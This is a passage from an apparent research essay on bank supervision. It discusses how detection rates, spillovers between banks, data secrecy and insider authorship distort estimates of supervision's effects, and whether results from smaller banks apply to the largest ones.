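Inspections of American nuclear plants show a similar pattern. *Nuclear Power* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), examined the findings of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors between 2000 and 2012. Inspectors recorded 153.6 minor findings per reactor in the western region and 57.1 in the southeast. Inspection time explains little of the gap, since western reactors received only 17% more hours. Western inspectors recorded 8.1 findings per 1,000 hours and southeastern inspectors 3.5, a ratio of 2.3. (GAO gives a ratio of more than 3.5, but it adjusts for the number of reactors twice.) Age is also an unlikely explanation, because the western reactors were younger.

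Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in the western region, told GAO that the region pursues minor findings more aggressively. Inspectors can also record several related issues as one finding or as many. But western plants may actually have had more problems. Companies with several plants, which can share lessons and resources, owned 24% of the reactors in the west and 94% in the southeast. GAO didn't separate these explanations and recommended that the NRC investigate. Serious findings differed less between regions, perhaps because inspectors have less discretion over them. Researchers therefore have reason to give more weight to problems that any competent inspector would record.

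Sometimes a change in detection is easy to see, as when Florida gave its restaurant inspectors handheld devices that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* estimates that the devices led inspectors to detect 11% more violations, after which restaurants may have gradually improved. Counting only violations would have made the devices look harmful. Disease outbreaks linked to restaurants are a better measure, because an inspector's checklist doesn't affect who is recorded as ill. These outbreaks fell as inspectors used the devices more, although this is only a correlation.

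Inspectors' attention can also fade. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new restaurant inspector in Florida reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit. If an inspector reports fewer violations on the second visit than on the first, the kitchen may be no cleaner. The restaurant may also have learned which violations that inspector cares about.

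### Separating violations from their detection

Let $p$ be the probability that a firm commits a violation and $q$ the probability that an inspector detects it. The share of firms with a recorded violation is then

$$r=p\,q$$

Suppose stricter inspections reduce the violation rate $p$ from 20% to 15% and raise the detection rate $q$ from 40% to 60%. Recorded violations rise from 8% to 9%, although actual violations have fallen by a quarter.

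The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed statistical models to estimate the two probabilities separately. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein 1990) covers the general approach, and *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein 1991) applies it to about 5,300 American tax returns from special audits for 1982 and 1985. One equation predicts how much income a taxpayer hides, using income, the tax rate and characteristics such as owning a business. The other predicts what share of that hidden income the examiner finds, using the return's complexity, the examiner's seniority and, for examiners with enough cases, the examiner's identity. If two examiners audit similar taxpayers and one finds evasion much more often, the model attributes the difference to detection.

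Feinstein estimated that examiners found about half of the hidden income on average, but this varied widely between examiners. Some of the variation arose because examiners tended to detect more on returns where evasion was more likely, perhaps because something made them suspicious. When his model allows for this, examiners' average detection rates still range from 40% to 70%.

The estimated differences between examiners' detection rates are more reliable than the estimated average rate. If 20% of taxpayers evade and examiners catch half of them, the records look the same as if 10% evade and examiners catch them all. Distinguishing these cases requires assumptions about how evasion and detection vary, and one result suggests that the model's assumptions may be wrong. The model implies that examiners detect a smaller share of false deductions than of hidden income, although deductions leave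 a paper trail and should be easier to check. Feinstein calls these estimates "somewhat troubling".

Some outside evidence supports the average. Feinstein estimates total underreporting for 1987 at $83.7 billion, close to the tax agency's figure of $84.9 billion. The agency used a different method, mainly having examiners recheck some returns with extra information. But the match may be partly luck, because a version of Feinstein's model that assumes examiners catch every false deduction implies about 40% more evasion for 1985. He suggests giving a set of reference cases to outstanding examiners. If they find nearly everything, their results give $p$, and a researcher can then work out $q$ for everyone else.

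Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used a similar method on more than 1,000 NRC inspections, with a model that also allows a violation to persist from one inspection to the next. Feinstein then studied how undetected violations relate to "abnormal occurrences" at the plants. This comparison helps test the model, because if it has correctly identified the plants where inspectors miss violations, those plants should have more trouble later.

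Bank researchers could try the same approach where state and federal examiners take turns examining a bank. The main obstacle is that Feinstein's tax model assumes examiners never report evasion that didn't happen. That assumption is much less safe for bank loans, because classifying a loan as bad is partly a forecast, and a strict examiner may be too pessimistic.

A direct test would have two examiners review the same loans, then follow the loans that only the stricter examiner marked as bad. The stricter examiner found real losses if most of those borrowers stopped paying, and was too harsh if most repaid. Both verdicts would have to stay hidden from the bank until the test ended, because the bank might otherwise refuse to renew a criticised loan and so cause the default that the examiner had predicted.

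## Does supervising one bank change what others do?

Comparisons between closely supervised banks and other banks assume that a bank's outcome depends only on its own supervision. But agencies have a limited number of examiners, banks notice what happens to their competitors, and a borrower who can't get a loan from one lender can try another. Supervising one bank can therefore change outcomes at other banks, which economists call a spillover. Even choosing the closely supervised banks by a perfect lottery doesn't prevent this, because the two groups can still affect each other afterwards.

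### Displacement and deterrence

Suppose two equally large groups of banks both have a distress rate of 6%. An agency moves some of its examiners from the second group to the first. Distress falls to 4% in the first group and rises to 7% in the second. A researcher who compares the groups finds a benefit of 3 percentage points, but average distress has fallen by only half a point, from 6% to 5.5%. Comparing changes instead of levels gives the same 3 points, because the first group improved by 2 points and the second got worse by 1.

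Suppose the agency instead hires new examiners for the first group. Managers in the second group worry that they will be next, so they become more careful too. Distress falls to 4% in the first group and 5% in the second. The researcher finds a benefit of only 1 point, although the extra supervision lowered distress in the first group by 2 points.

| | Watched banks | Unwatched banks | Benefit the comparison shows | True gain at watched banks | Fall in average distress |
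|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 4% | 7% | 3 points | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Deterrence | 4% | 5% | 1 point | 2 points | 1.5 points |

The comparison makes the first policy look three times as effective as the second, but the first policy reduces average distress only a third as much.

More generally, let $p_0$ be the distress rate without the policy, $p_w$ and $p_u$ the rates at watched and unwatched banks with it, and $\pi$ the share of banks that the agency watches. The change in average distress is

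$$\pi\,(p_w-p_u)+(p_u-p_0)$$

An ordinary comparison measures only $p_w-p_u$. It misses the spillover, $p_u-p_0$, which matters most when the agency watches few banks. If the agency watches 10% of banks and their distress rate is 3 points lower than the others', that difference contributes −0.3 points to the total effect. A spillover that raised the distress rate at the other banks by 0.3 points would cancel the whole benefit, and few studies could detect a rise that small.

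### Moving supervisors to the largest banks

The Federal Reserve moved supervisors on a large scale after 2008. Its supervision staff grew by about half, but companies with less than $10 billion in assets got about 24% fewer hours than before, for a given size and rating. Larger companies got about 48% more. (Eisenbach and colleagues say 90%, but that is the change relative to the smaller companies.)

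The economists used their model of how supervisors allocate hours to simulate what would have happened without this shift, keeping each district's total hours the same. The table reverses their comparison to show the effect of the shift.

| | Change in the yearly probability of severe stress (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Companies under $10 billion | +1.10 |
| Larger companies | −0.12 |
| All companies, counted equally | +0.88 |
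| All companies, weighted by assets | +0.02 |

About four fifths of the companies are small, so these figures imply that the shift put roughly 40 small companies into severe stress for each large one it spared. The shift could still be worthwhile, since the average large company has 55 times the assets of the average small one. But the very largest companies benefited least, which is why the effects roughly cancel when the economists weight companies by assets. Supervisors might prefer the shift anyway, because the failure of a very large bank can do more harm, relative to its assets, than the failure of a small one.

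The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a given percentage change in hours has the same effect at companies of any size. Large companies get more than 20 times as many hours as small ones on average, so moving 69 hours between them changes the large company's hours by 1% and the small one's by 23%. The model therefore almost guarantees that small companies lose more than large ones gain. If extra hours do more at large companies than the model assumes, the shift had a better overall effect than the result suggests. The size-rank instrument, which mostly concerns large companies, does give a higher estimate, though not a very reliable one.

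A second simulation takes the extra hours that supervisors spend on the largest companies in each district and spreads them over the whole district. The average probability of severe stress falls by 0.57 points, but the asset-weighted average again barely changes.

Displacement is less of a problem for the economists' main estimates, because they measure hours at every company. Suppose supervisors move 100 hours from one company to another, which raises the risk of distress by 2 percentage points at the first and lowers it by 2 at the second. The gap in risk is 4 points and the gap in hours is 200, so the estimated effect is still correct at 2 points per 100 hours. A researcher who knows only which banks had an extra examination can't correct for displacement this way.

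### Publicity and deterrence

The best evidence on deterrence comes from workplace safety. In 2009 OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, told its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cut-off to study how publicity about one workplace affects others. The regression discontinuity compares workplaces near a firm whose penalty was just above the cut-off with workplaces near a firm whose penalty was just below it. OSHA didn't announce the cut-off publicly, so employers had no reason to negotiate their penalties down to just below it.

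An OSHA press release about one workplace reduced violations by 73% at others in the same sector within five kilometres. Johnson (2017), the working paper, puts the reduction at 1.7 violations. OSHA can find violations only where it inspects, so the result could partly reflect which workplaces it chose to visit. But Johnson (2017) also finds fewer inspections triggered by deaths and other very serious accidents, which are much harder to overlook.

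These neighbours would make a poor control group because the press release reduces their violations too. An earlier study that Johnson cites found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. If every workplace starts with 2.3 violations, the inspected one ends up with about 1.2 at best, while each neighbour ends up with about 0.6 after the press release. A researcher who compared them would wrongly conclude that inspections make workplaces less safe.

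According to the published article, OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The working paper's figure was "at least 40", so the result is sensitive to the conversion method. The 73% figure is the same in the working paper and in *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article.

An effect this large is unlikely among banks. Workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong, which suggests that employers feared their workers' reaction more than another visit from OSHA. Insured depositors have much less reason to react to bad news about a bank, and the law keeps most of that news secret. The closest equivalent in banking is a public enforcement action, and *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* concludes from existing research that these sanctions do deter banks that haven't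 received one. A study that uses those banks as its control group will therefore tend to understate the effect of sanctions.

### Lending that moves outside supervision

Risk can also move to firms that bank supervisors don't examine. In March 2013 the three federal banking agencies issued guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. The guidance raised concerns about companies whose debt exceeded six times their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Examiners could criticise a loan if the borrower seemed unable to repay either all of its senior secured debt or at least half of its total debt within five to seven years. This applied even to loans that a bank arranged only to sell, according to White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending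 Guidance*.

Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, find that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies clarified it in November 2014. They find that it also caused leveraged lending to move to nonbanks, such as investment funds. *Prudential Policies and Their Impact on Credit in the United States* likewise finds that risky term loans became a notably smaller share of new lending at regulated banks after the clarification.

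Suppose, for example, that banks make $100 billion of risky loans and nonbanks make $50 billion. After new guidance, banks make $60 billion and nonbanks make $80 billion, so total risky lending falls by only $10 billion. A researcher who looked at banks alone would estimate the effect at −$40 billion, and one who used nonbanks as the control group in a difference-in-differences would estimate it at −$70 billion.

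Even the $40 billion may overstate how much safer the banks became. Kim and colleagues find that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for their additional leveraged lending. If nonbanks in the example borrowed $20 billion of their extra $30 billion from banks, the banks' exposure would have fallen by $20 billion, not $40 billion. A loan to a fund still carries risk, though usually less than a loan to the fund's borrowers, because the fund's investors take the first losses.

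The shift of risky lending to nonbanks doesn't necessarily mean the guidance failed. Nonbanks have no insured deposits, so the shift may have been partly successful if the aim was to protect the deposit insurance fund. Kim and colleagues also don't find that nonbanks lent on laxer terms than banks. But the guidance did less to reduce risky corporate debt than the banks' figures suggest.

In December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance, citing among their reasons that it had pushed this lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter" (OCC 2025). But the guidance had already lost much of its force by 2018, when the heads of the Federal Reserve and the OCC said publicly that it didn't bind banks. The withdrawal may therefore have changed little, so if little of the lending returns to banks, that wouldn't show that the guidance's original effect was small.

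Lending that leaves the banks also becomes harder to measure. In June 2026, members of Congress questioned regulators about bank loans to private credit firms, nonbanks that lend directly to companies (Campbell 2026, *Lawmakers press bank regulators on private credit risks*). In October, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that private credit didn't seem to pose additional risks to the financial system at the moment, but that more information about this opaque market was needed (Volkova 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*).

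Borrowers can move between banks as well. *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* describes studies in which risky lending shifted from banks that faced supervisory stress tests to banks that didn't, though it adds that most people think the benefits of the tests outweigh this. Similar shifts could affect the results of the Italian study of inspections, which compared loans to the same firm from an inspected and an uninspected bank. If the inspected bank cuts a firm's credit by €30,000 and the other bank lends it €20,000 more, the comparison gives a fall of €50,000, but the firm has lost only €10,000 in credit. Studies of individual banks therefore can't settle whether closer supervision reduces lending across the banking system.

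### What researchers can do about spillovers

One solution is to compare whole regions or markets. If examiners move between banks in the same district, the district's average distress rate includes both the gains and the losses. Johnson cites a study of environmental enforcement that takes this approach, in which Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that inspections leading to a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect.

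The study of thrifts that lost their supervisors when an office moved to Dallas also compares whole districts, so competition between thrifts in the affected district can't distort its main result. But competition between thrifts and commercial banks can distort its check for a regional boom, which found that commercial banks' risky lending didn't rise. If the thrifts were taking property customers from the commercial banks, there could have been a boom without a rise in the banks' risky lending.

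An agency could learn more by also varying the share of banks it watches closely from market to market. Suppose it randomly chose some markets in which to watch a random half of the banks closely, and left supervision unchanged in the rest. If distress is 6% in the unchanged markets, and 5% at unwatched banks and 4% at watched banks in the others, the deterrent effect is a reduction of 1 percentage point and the full effect on watched banks is a reduction of 2 points. Because there are far fewer markets than banks, such a study has much less statistical power. The markets must also be separate enough that neither examiners nor borrowers move between them.

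Researchers can also measure how close each bank is to the watched ones. In the simplest version, they estimate

$$Y_j=a+\beta D_j+\theta N_j+e_j$$

where $Y_j$ is distress at bank $j$, $D_j$ is 1 if supervisors watch it closely, and $N_j$ is the number of closely watched banks nearby. A positive $\theta$ suggests displacement and a negative one suggests deterrence. "Nearby" needn't mean geographical distance. For displacement, it should mean banks that share the same pool of examiners, and for lending, banks that compete for the same borrowers. Banks near many watched banks may also differ in other ways, for example because they are in cities, so researchers still need a natural experiment like Johnson's cut-off. And if a spillover reaches every bank in the country equally, it becomes part of the constant $a$ and the researcher can't see it at all.

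When neither approach is possible, researchers can report bounds. Suppose an agency supervises half of the banks, their distress rate is 3 points lower than the others', and the spillover is somewhere between −1 and +1 point. By the formula above, average distress has then fallen by between 0.5 and 2.5 points, so the policy helped wherever the spillover lies in that range. If the gap were only 1 point, the change in average distress would lie between a fall of 1.5 points and a rise of 0.5, and researchers couldn't tell whether the policy helped.

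Bounds on displacement and deterrence need to be justified. Data on supervisory hours can limit the estimate of displacement. If the unwatched banks lost 10% of their hours, Eisenbach and colleagues' combined estimate implies a rise in severe stress of about 0.24 points. Deterrence is harder to bound because unwatched banks may improve more than watched ones. The neighbours in Johnson's study improved more than inspected workplaces usually do.

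## Who can see the data, and does it affect the findings?

Hardly anyone outside the Federal Reserve can find out how many hours its examiners spend at a particular bank. American law also keeps bank ratings, examination reports and private demands for correction secret. The economists who can measure supervision directly therefore tend to work for the agencies that carry it out, while others rely on the little information that is public. This limits who can check the results and may also affect what they are.

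### What the law keeps secret

Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 8 allows agencies to withhold information related to reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions. Exemption 5 covers privileged memos within and between agencies, including those protected by a "bank examination privilege". The Federal Reserve's legal definition of confidential supervisory information includes anything derived from or related to such information, which is broad enough to include examiners' hours at a named bank.

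Banks can't freely publish their own reports either. Under current rules, which the OCC (2026) has proposed to change, a national bank needs the agency's approval to disclose such information, except to people such as its lawyers and auditors. An examination report stays confidential even after the bank has closed. In *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that bank employees face criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure.

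Outside researchers can ask an agency for records, which it may refuse to release, but they usually get access by writing a study with someone who works there. Some information also becomes public when a bank fails. If the failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the supervising agency's inspector general must review what went wrong, and the published review usually includes the bank's past ratings. But these reviews can't show how often examiners made the same criticisms at banks that survived.

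The agencies began to loosen the rules in 2026, mainly for the benefit of banks. Bowman argued in January that the definition of confidential information was too broad and that secrecy could shield abusive supervision. The FDIC's board approved a proposal on June 25, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026), and the OCC followed in August. Both proposals would let banks share more information without asking first. Only the OCC would drop its references to criminal prosecution, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*. Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* reports that Senator Bill Hagerty has also urged the agencies to let banks show confidential information to members of Congress.

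The Federal Reserve has published a manual that its staff use to supervise the largest banks. The manual helps outsiders understand the procedures, but it contains none of the data they would need to measure the effects of supervision.

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive similarly allows supervisors to disclose confidential information, in general, only in a summary or aggregate form that doesn't identify individual banks. But since 2020 the European Central Bank has published the Pillar 2 requirement, the extra capital it requires of each large bank it supervises directly. The requirement depends partly on supervisors' judgment of the bank, so outsiders can use it as a rough yearly measure of how worried supervisors are, although the scores behind it remain secret.

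*Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* reports that Pillar 2 requirements have led banks to hold more capital and take less risk. Publishing the requirements doesn't remove selection bias, because supervisors demand more capital from banks they worry about.

### What outsiders use instead

The most obvious substitute is a count of public enforcement orders. But an order can be the last resort after a private demand has failed, as Hirtle and Kovner note. If examiners make $M$ private demands, banks comply with a share $c$ of them, and the agency goes public with a share $e$ of the rest, the number of public orders from this process is

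$$O=M\,(1-c)\,e$$

Suppose a strict agency makes 100 demands, banks comply with 95% of them, and the agency issues public orders for 80% of the rest, which makes 4 orders. A lax agency makes 60 demands, banks comply with 70%, and the agency issues public orders for half of the rest, which makes 9. An outsider who counts public orders would conclude that the lax agency is more than twice as strict.

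Studies that rely on public orders also date the start of supervisors' intervention too late. Suppose examiners privately tell a bank in 2020 to improve its lending, and its share of bad loans falls from 6% to 4% by 2022. The agency then issues a public order because the bank hasn't done everything examiners asked, and the share falls to 3% by 2024. Even if supervision caused the entire improvement, a study that measures from the public order would find a fall of one percentage point instead of three.

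Size cut-offs are a better substitute because anyone can look up a bank's assets. But outsiders can use them to estimate only the jump in outcomes at the cut-off, $J_Y$. The effect of a longer gap between examinations is $J_Y/J_D$, and computing the jump in the actual gap, $J_D$, requires examination dates, which are secret. If $J_Y$ is close to zero, an outsider can't tell whether examinations do little or whether examiners examined banks on both sides of the cut-off equally often.

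Outsiders also don't know which banks have a good enough rating to qualify for the longer cycle. If only 70% of the banks below the line qualify, including the other 30% shrinks the jump in outcomes by about a third. Rezende and Wu avoided both problems in their study of the examination cycle because they worked at the Federal Reserve and had the dates and ratings.

A third approach uses the distance between a bank and its examiners' office, or the closure of that office. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found that banks took on more debt after a federal regulator closed the field office that supervised them. This suggests that nearby examiners restrain banks. But distance doesn't measure how many hours examiners spend at a bank or how strict they are. A closure may also move a bank to a larger office with more specialists, so that it gets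 fewer but better visits. Simple comparisons by distance can also mislead because remote banks tend to be rural and have different borrowers.

These substitutes introduce errors in different directions. Counting enforcement orders can make a strict agency look lax, while ignoring eligibility makes an effect look smaller. Agreement between studies that use different substitutes is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between studies that use the same one.

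### Who can repeat the work?

The table shows how many of the economists behind the main studies with confidential data worked for the central bank whose records they used.

| Study | Main confidential data | Economists at that central bank |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenbach and colleagues | Hours and ratings | 2 of 3 |
| Hirtle and colleagues | Hours and ratings | 3 of 3 |
| Rezende and Wu | Examination dates and ratings | 2 of 2 |
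| Agarwal and colleagues | Ratings | 1 of 4 |
| Correia and colleagues | Examination dates and ratings | 2 of 3 |
| Passalacqua and colleagues | Inspection records | 3 of 4 |

Outside economists can read these studies, find inconsistencies and question the assumptions, but they can't rerun the main analysis. For example, the study of rotating examiners reports suspiciously large dividend payments. Anyone can recompute the average dividend from banks' public reports, but a researcher would also need to know who examined each bank and when to correct the estimated effect of an early federal examination.

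Economists at the same agency can repeat each other's work, but this is a weaker check when the studies share data and methods. The two studies of supervisory hours agree, but both used the Federal Reserve's records, included economists from the New York Fed, and used a bank's size rank within its district as an instrument. If supervisors record their hours inaccurately, or if the largest banks in a district are safer for reasons other than supervision, both studies could be wrong in the same way.

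Even the reviews of this research come mostly from insiders. Hirtle and Kovner both worked at the New York Fed when they wrote their review. *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* has twelve authors, all of whom work for central banks or supervisors.

### Who chooses the questions?

An agency that controls access to data can influence research through the studies it allows, even if it never changes a result. It could approve a study of whether extra examiner hours reduce a bank's risk, but refuse one about why examiners missed warnings at a bank that later failed. It's hard to know how often this happens, because outsiders don't see which requests agencies refuse or which studies researchers never bother to propose.

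*Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* notes that there is little academic research on supervisors' own culture, compared with research on governance and risk culture at banks. This gap is weak evidence of interference by agencies. It could arise because agencies prefer to have others studied, but culture is also hard to measure, and banks far outnumber supervisors.

### Do insiders favour their institution?

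Employees may have reasons to find that their agency does a good job. Their managers may review drafts and decide on promotions, and the employees may sincerely believe in their colleagues' work. But no study seems to compare insiders' and outsiders' estimates of the effects of bank supervision.

The closest evidence concerns quantitative easing, in which central banks buy large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty Shades of QE*, compared 54 studies of its effects on output or inflation in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. Papers by central bank researchers reported larger effects than papers by academics, and used more positive language in their abstracts. Central bank researchers who found larger effects on output also had better careers afterwards. In a survey, central banks reported that their management was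 substantially involved in research. (Two of the four economists behind the comparison worked at central banks themselves.)

Weale and Wieladek (2022) objected that some of these differences lose statistical significance when unusually large or small estimates are given less weight. Fabo and colleagues replied that there was no good reason to discount those estimates, since most came from influential central bank papers in respectable journals. Their reply is fair if the question is what central banks have told the public, but it leaves the typical difference between the two groups less certain than the average one.

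A gap between central bankers' and academics' findings also doesn't show which group is biased. Central bankers may understand the policy better, academics may gain from publishing a surprising result, and the two groups could have chosen different methods for good reasons. The link between finding large effects and career success is what one would expect if central banks rewarded convenient findings, but the researchers who found large effects may simply have been better economists.

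It would be even harder to make such a comparison for supervision, because insiders and outsiders have different data. Suppose the true benefit of closer supervision is $\beta$. Insiders measure supervision well but exaggerate its benefit by $b$. Outsiders are unbiased but use a poor substitute, so they find only a share $\lambda$ of the benefit. The gap between their estimates is

$$(\beta+b)-\lambda\beta=(1-\lambda)\beta+b$$

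If closer supervision prevents distress at 2 banks in 100 and the outsiders' substitute captures half of that effect, insiders will report a benefit one percentage point larger even if they are completely honest. Isolating $b$ would require both groups to analyse the same data.

The studies give some reassurance because they include results that reflect badly on the researchers' employer, the Federal Reserve. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that supervisors give risky companies too little weight, which weakens their response to risk by about 30%. They also find that the Federal Reserve's regional structure raises the average risk of distress. But the same study ends with a calculation that favours a larger supervision budget and relies on much weaker evidence.

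Outsiders have also found benefits. University researchers Granja and Leuz found that small business lending rose under stricter supervisors, and Bisetti found that shareholders valued the Federal Reserve's monitoring. Insider bias is therefore unlikely to explain all the favourable evidence, though it could still exaggerate some estimates.

The direction of any bias may also change with an agency's leadership. In her January speech, Bowman said that the failure of Silicon Valley Bank had "exposed critical flaws in our prior supervisory approach", and she criticised examiners for spreading their attention too widely. An economist who wanted to please the leadership in 2026 might emphasise the costs of intrusive supervision instead of its benefits.

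### The case for secrecy

The OCC gives two main reasons to keep supervisory information confidential. The first is that bad news could drive away a bank's customers and investors and even start a run. The second is that disclosure could make banks and examiners less candid. Banks may tell examiners less if the public could learn what they said, and examiners may soften their criticism if it could bring down the bank.

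The danger of bank runs is a strong reason not to publish current ratings. Most badly rated banks survive, so a run set off by a rating would probably hit a bank that would otherwise have stayed open. Even the hours examiners spend on a bank are sensitive, because they rise so steeply as ratings worsen that people could often guess the rating from them.

The risk of causing a bank run is a weaker reason for confidentiality as information ages, and a bank that has already closed can't suffer a run. Preserving candour is a better reason to protect old records, because bankers may speak more carefully today if they expect publication later, though it's unclear how much more carefully. Hirtle and Kovner conclude that investors learn something from supervisory disclosures, but that it's hard to separate the effects of disclosure from those of other changes in supervision and regulation.

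### How agencies could let outsiders in

The OCC has proposed to stop withholding records at least 25 years old just because they contain confidential supervisory information. It could still withhold them if an exemption applied and it had good cause. The OCC argues that records this old reveal little about a bank's current condition, and that releasing them would help academics understand how it supervises banks.

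At the end of 2026, a 25-year limit would open records up to 2001. That includes the wave of failures that peaked in 1989, but records from the 2008 crisis would stay closed until 2033. A 10-year limit would open most of them now. The OCC has asked for comments on the age limit and on whether it should aggregate or anonymise the data before releasing it. The proposal also counts the Federal Home Loan Bank Board as a predecessor of the OCC, so researchers might be able to get records about the thrifts that lost their supervisors when the Little Rock office moved, if the OCC still holds those records.

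Researchers would have to request these records under the Freedom of Information Act, which provides documents rather than a ready-made dataset. Some evidence may never reach the archive. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agencies said they would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination data, partly by reviewing it at the bank. This protects banks from hackers, but it also means the agencies may have no copy of some documents to release in 25 years.

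The proposal would also let banks give confidential information to non-profit organisations, including universities and think tanks, which could publish anonymised totals. This would be quick, but banks would choose whether to take part. Suppose 20 of 100 banks think their examiners were too harsh. If 60% of those banks share their reports and only 20% of the others do, the study will include 28 banks, and 12 of them (43%) will think their examiners were too harsh, compared with 20% of all banks. Trade associations could use the data for lobbying, which gives banks with complaints another reason to volunteer. The recipient would also have to return or destroy the data when the project ended, so nobody could use its copy to check the results later.

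Agencies could instead set up secure data rooms, where approved outsiders analyse confidential records and staff check that the results don't identify a bank before releasing them. Germany's central bank already gives outside researchers access to data on individual banks this way. For supervision, a data room would work better than publishing anonymised records, because researchers need to know a bank's size, location and loans, and anyone could use those details to find the same bank in public reports. A data room could also hold the text of examination reports. Recent work cited in *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* suggests that their tone contains information that the ratings leave out.

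Outside co-authors are easier to arrange, and several of the main studies already have them. They are only a partial safeguard against bias, because a professor whose salary doesn't come from the agency may still depend on it for the next dataset. The safeguard would be stronger if a panel independent of the supervision staff granted access to the data, and if the agency promised in advance not to block publication except to protect confidentiality.

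An agency might be able to let outsiders check a finished study without giving them access to the real records. It could publish the study's computer code with an artificial dataset that has the same structure as the real one. Outsiders could change the code, test that it runs, and send it back for staff to run on the real records. The results could show, for example, whether the estimated benefit of extra hours remains when the analysis uses ratings from before the examiners arrived.

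## Do results from small banks hold for the largest?

A study's result may be correct for the banks it covers but not for others. External validity is the extent to which a result holds beyond the cases studied. It is a broader concern than whether an estimate is a local effect, because it also involves banks that never appear in the data. In bank supervision, external validity is weakest for the giant banks, whose failure would do the most damage. Every giant bank has a resident team of examiners who work there all year, so researchers can't compare it with a similar bank that has no such team.

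Researchers have never observed a giant bank without a resident supervisory team, so they can't directly measure how these teams affect giant banks. More data wouldn't solve this problem, though it would help where there are too few failures to detect an effect. Researchers can only extrapolate from smaller banks or look for another kind of evidence.

### Similar banks in different districts

The closest evidence comes from Hirtle and colleagues, who use the extra attention that supervisors give to the largest companies in each Federal Reserve district. The district boundaries date from 1913, and banking has moved around the country since then, so a company near the top of one district can be very similar to a company that ranks much lower in another.

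The economists classed a company as closely supervised if it was among the five largest in its district or had assets within 25% of the fifth-largest. For each of these companies, in each quarter from 1991 to 2014, they looked for two similar companies in other districts that weren't among the largest there. They judged similarity by a propensity score, the estimated chance that a company is in the closely supervised group given characteristics such as its size, number of legal entities, mix of loans and deposits, and local market share. From 2006, when records of supervisors' hours begin, the closely supervised companies got about twice as many hours as their matches.

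The table shows the averages for the two groups. Volatility is the standard deviation of a company's return on assets over the following two years.

| | Closely supervised | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans (share of loans) | 1.43% | 1.90% |
| Chance of an extremely high share of bad loans | 3% | 8% |
| Volatility of return on assets (points) | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Return on assets | 1.02% | 0.97% |
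| Yearly growth in assets | 11.0% | 10.7% |
| Yearly growth in lending | 12.5% | 11.8% |

Closely supervised companies had fewer bad loans and steadier profits. The differences in profit and growth were small and not statistically significant. Hirtle and colleagues conclude that supervision lowers risk without significantly reducing growth or profits.

The evidence on profits is fairly strong. When the economists also allow for differences between districts in each quarter, the 95% confidence interval for return on assets rules out a fall of more than about 0.1 percentage points. The evidence on lending is weaker. In the same comparison, lending at closely supervised companies grew 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly, with an interval from about −3.3 to +2.1 points. A three-point slowdown would be substantial, and the data don't exclude it.

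The two main results on risk also weaken in some of the economists' checks. Leaving out the New York district shrinks the gap in bad loans to 0.1 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Also matching companies on recent profits, growth and market value reduces the gap in volatility to 0.06 points, which isn't significant either. But share prices at closely supervised companies were less volatile in both checks, so the reduction in risk probably isn't just a product of one accounting measure.

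The size of the effect is harder to believe. The economists calculate that 20% more supervisory hours reduce a company's risk as much as extra capital worth roughly 1.5% of its assets. The typical matched company had about $10 billion in assets and got about 290 hours a quarter from its Reserve Bank. For this company, 20% more hours is about six weeks of one person's work a year, and the extra capital is about $150 million. The economists say they aren't claiming that hours can simply replace capital, and that hours are only a proxy for supervisory attention. Even so, the comparison suggests that the estimate is too large or that something besides hours made these companies safer.

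#### Benefits in downturns

Most of the benefit appears when banks in general are doing badly. The closely supervised companies' share of bad loans was only about 0.1 percentage points lower than their matches' share in ordinary times, but 0.8 points lower in downturns. For commercial property loans, the gap grew from almost nothing to about 1.5 points. This pattern would be expected if supervisors mainly restrain lending that goes wrong only in downturns.

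*How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020), the economists' summary for general readers on Liberty Street Economics, also presents the larger gap in profit volatility during downturns as an established result, although by the study's own figures chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 16% of the time. The result for commercial property loans is firmer and holds after the study allows for differences between districts. But the study covers only three recessions, and the economists say the results depend on defining downturns by banks' losses instead of official recession dates.

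#### How many giants were in the comparison?

The economists found matches for 2,959 of 4,835 quarterly observations of closely supervised companies, or 61%. The study's averages imply that the unmatched companies typically had about $50 billion in assets. The largest company they could match had just under $100 billion, while at least 23 holding companies in the United States had more than $100 billion at the end of 2014.

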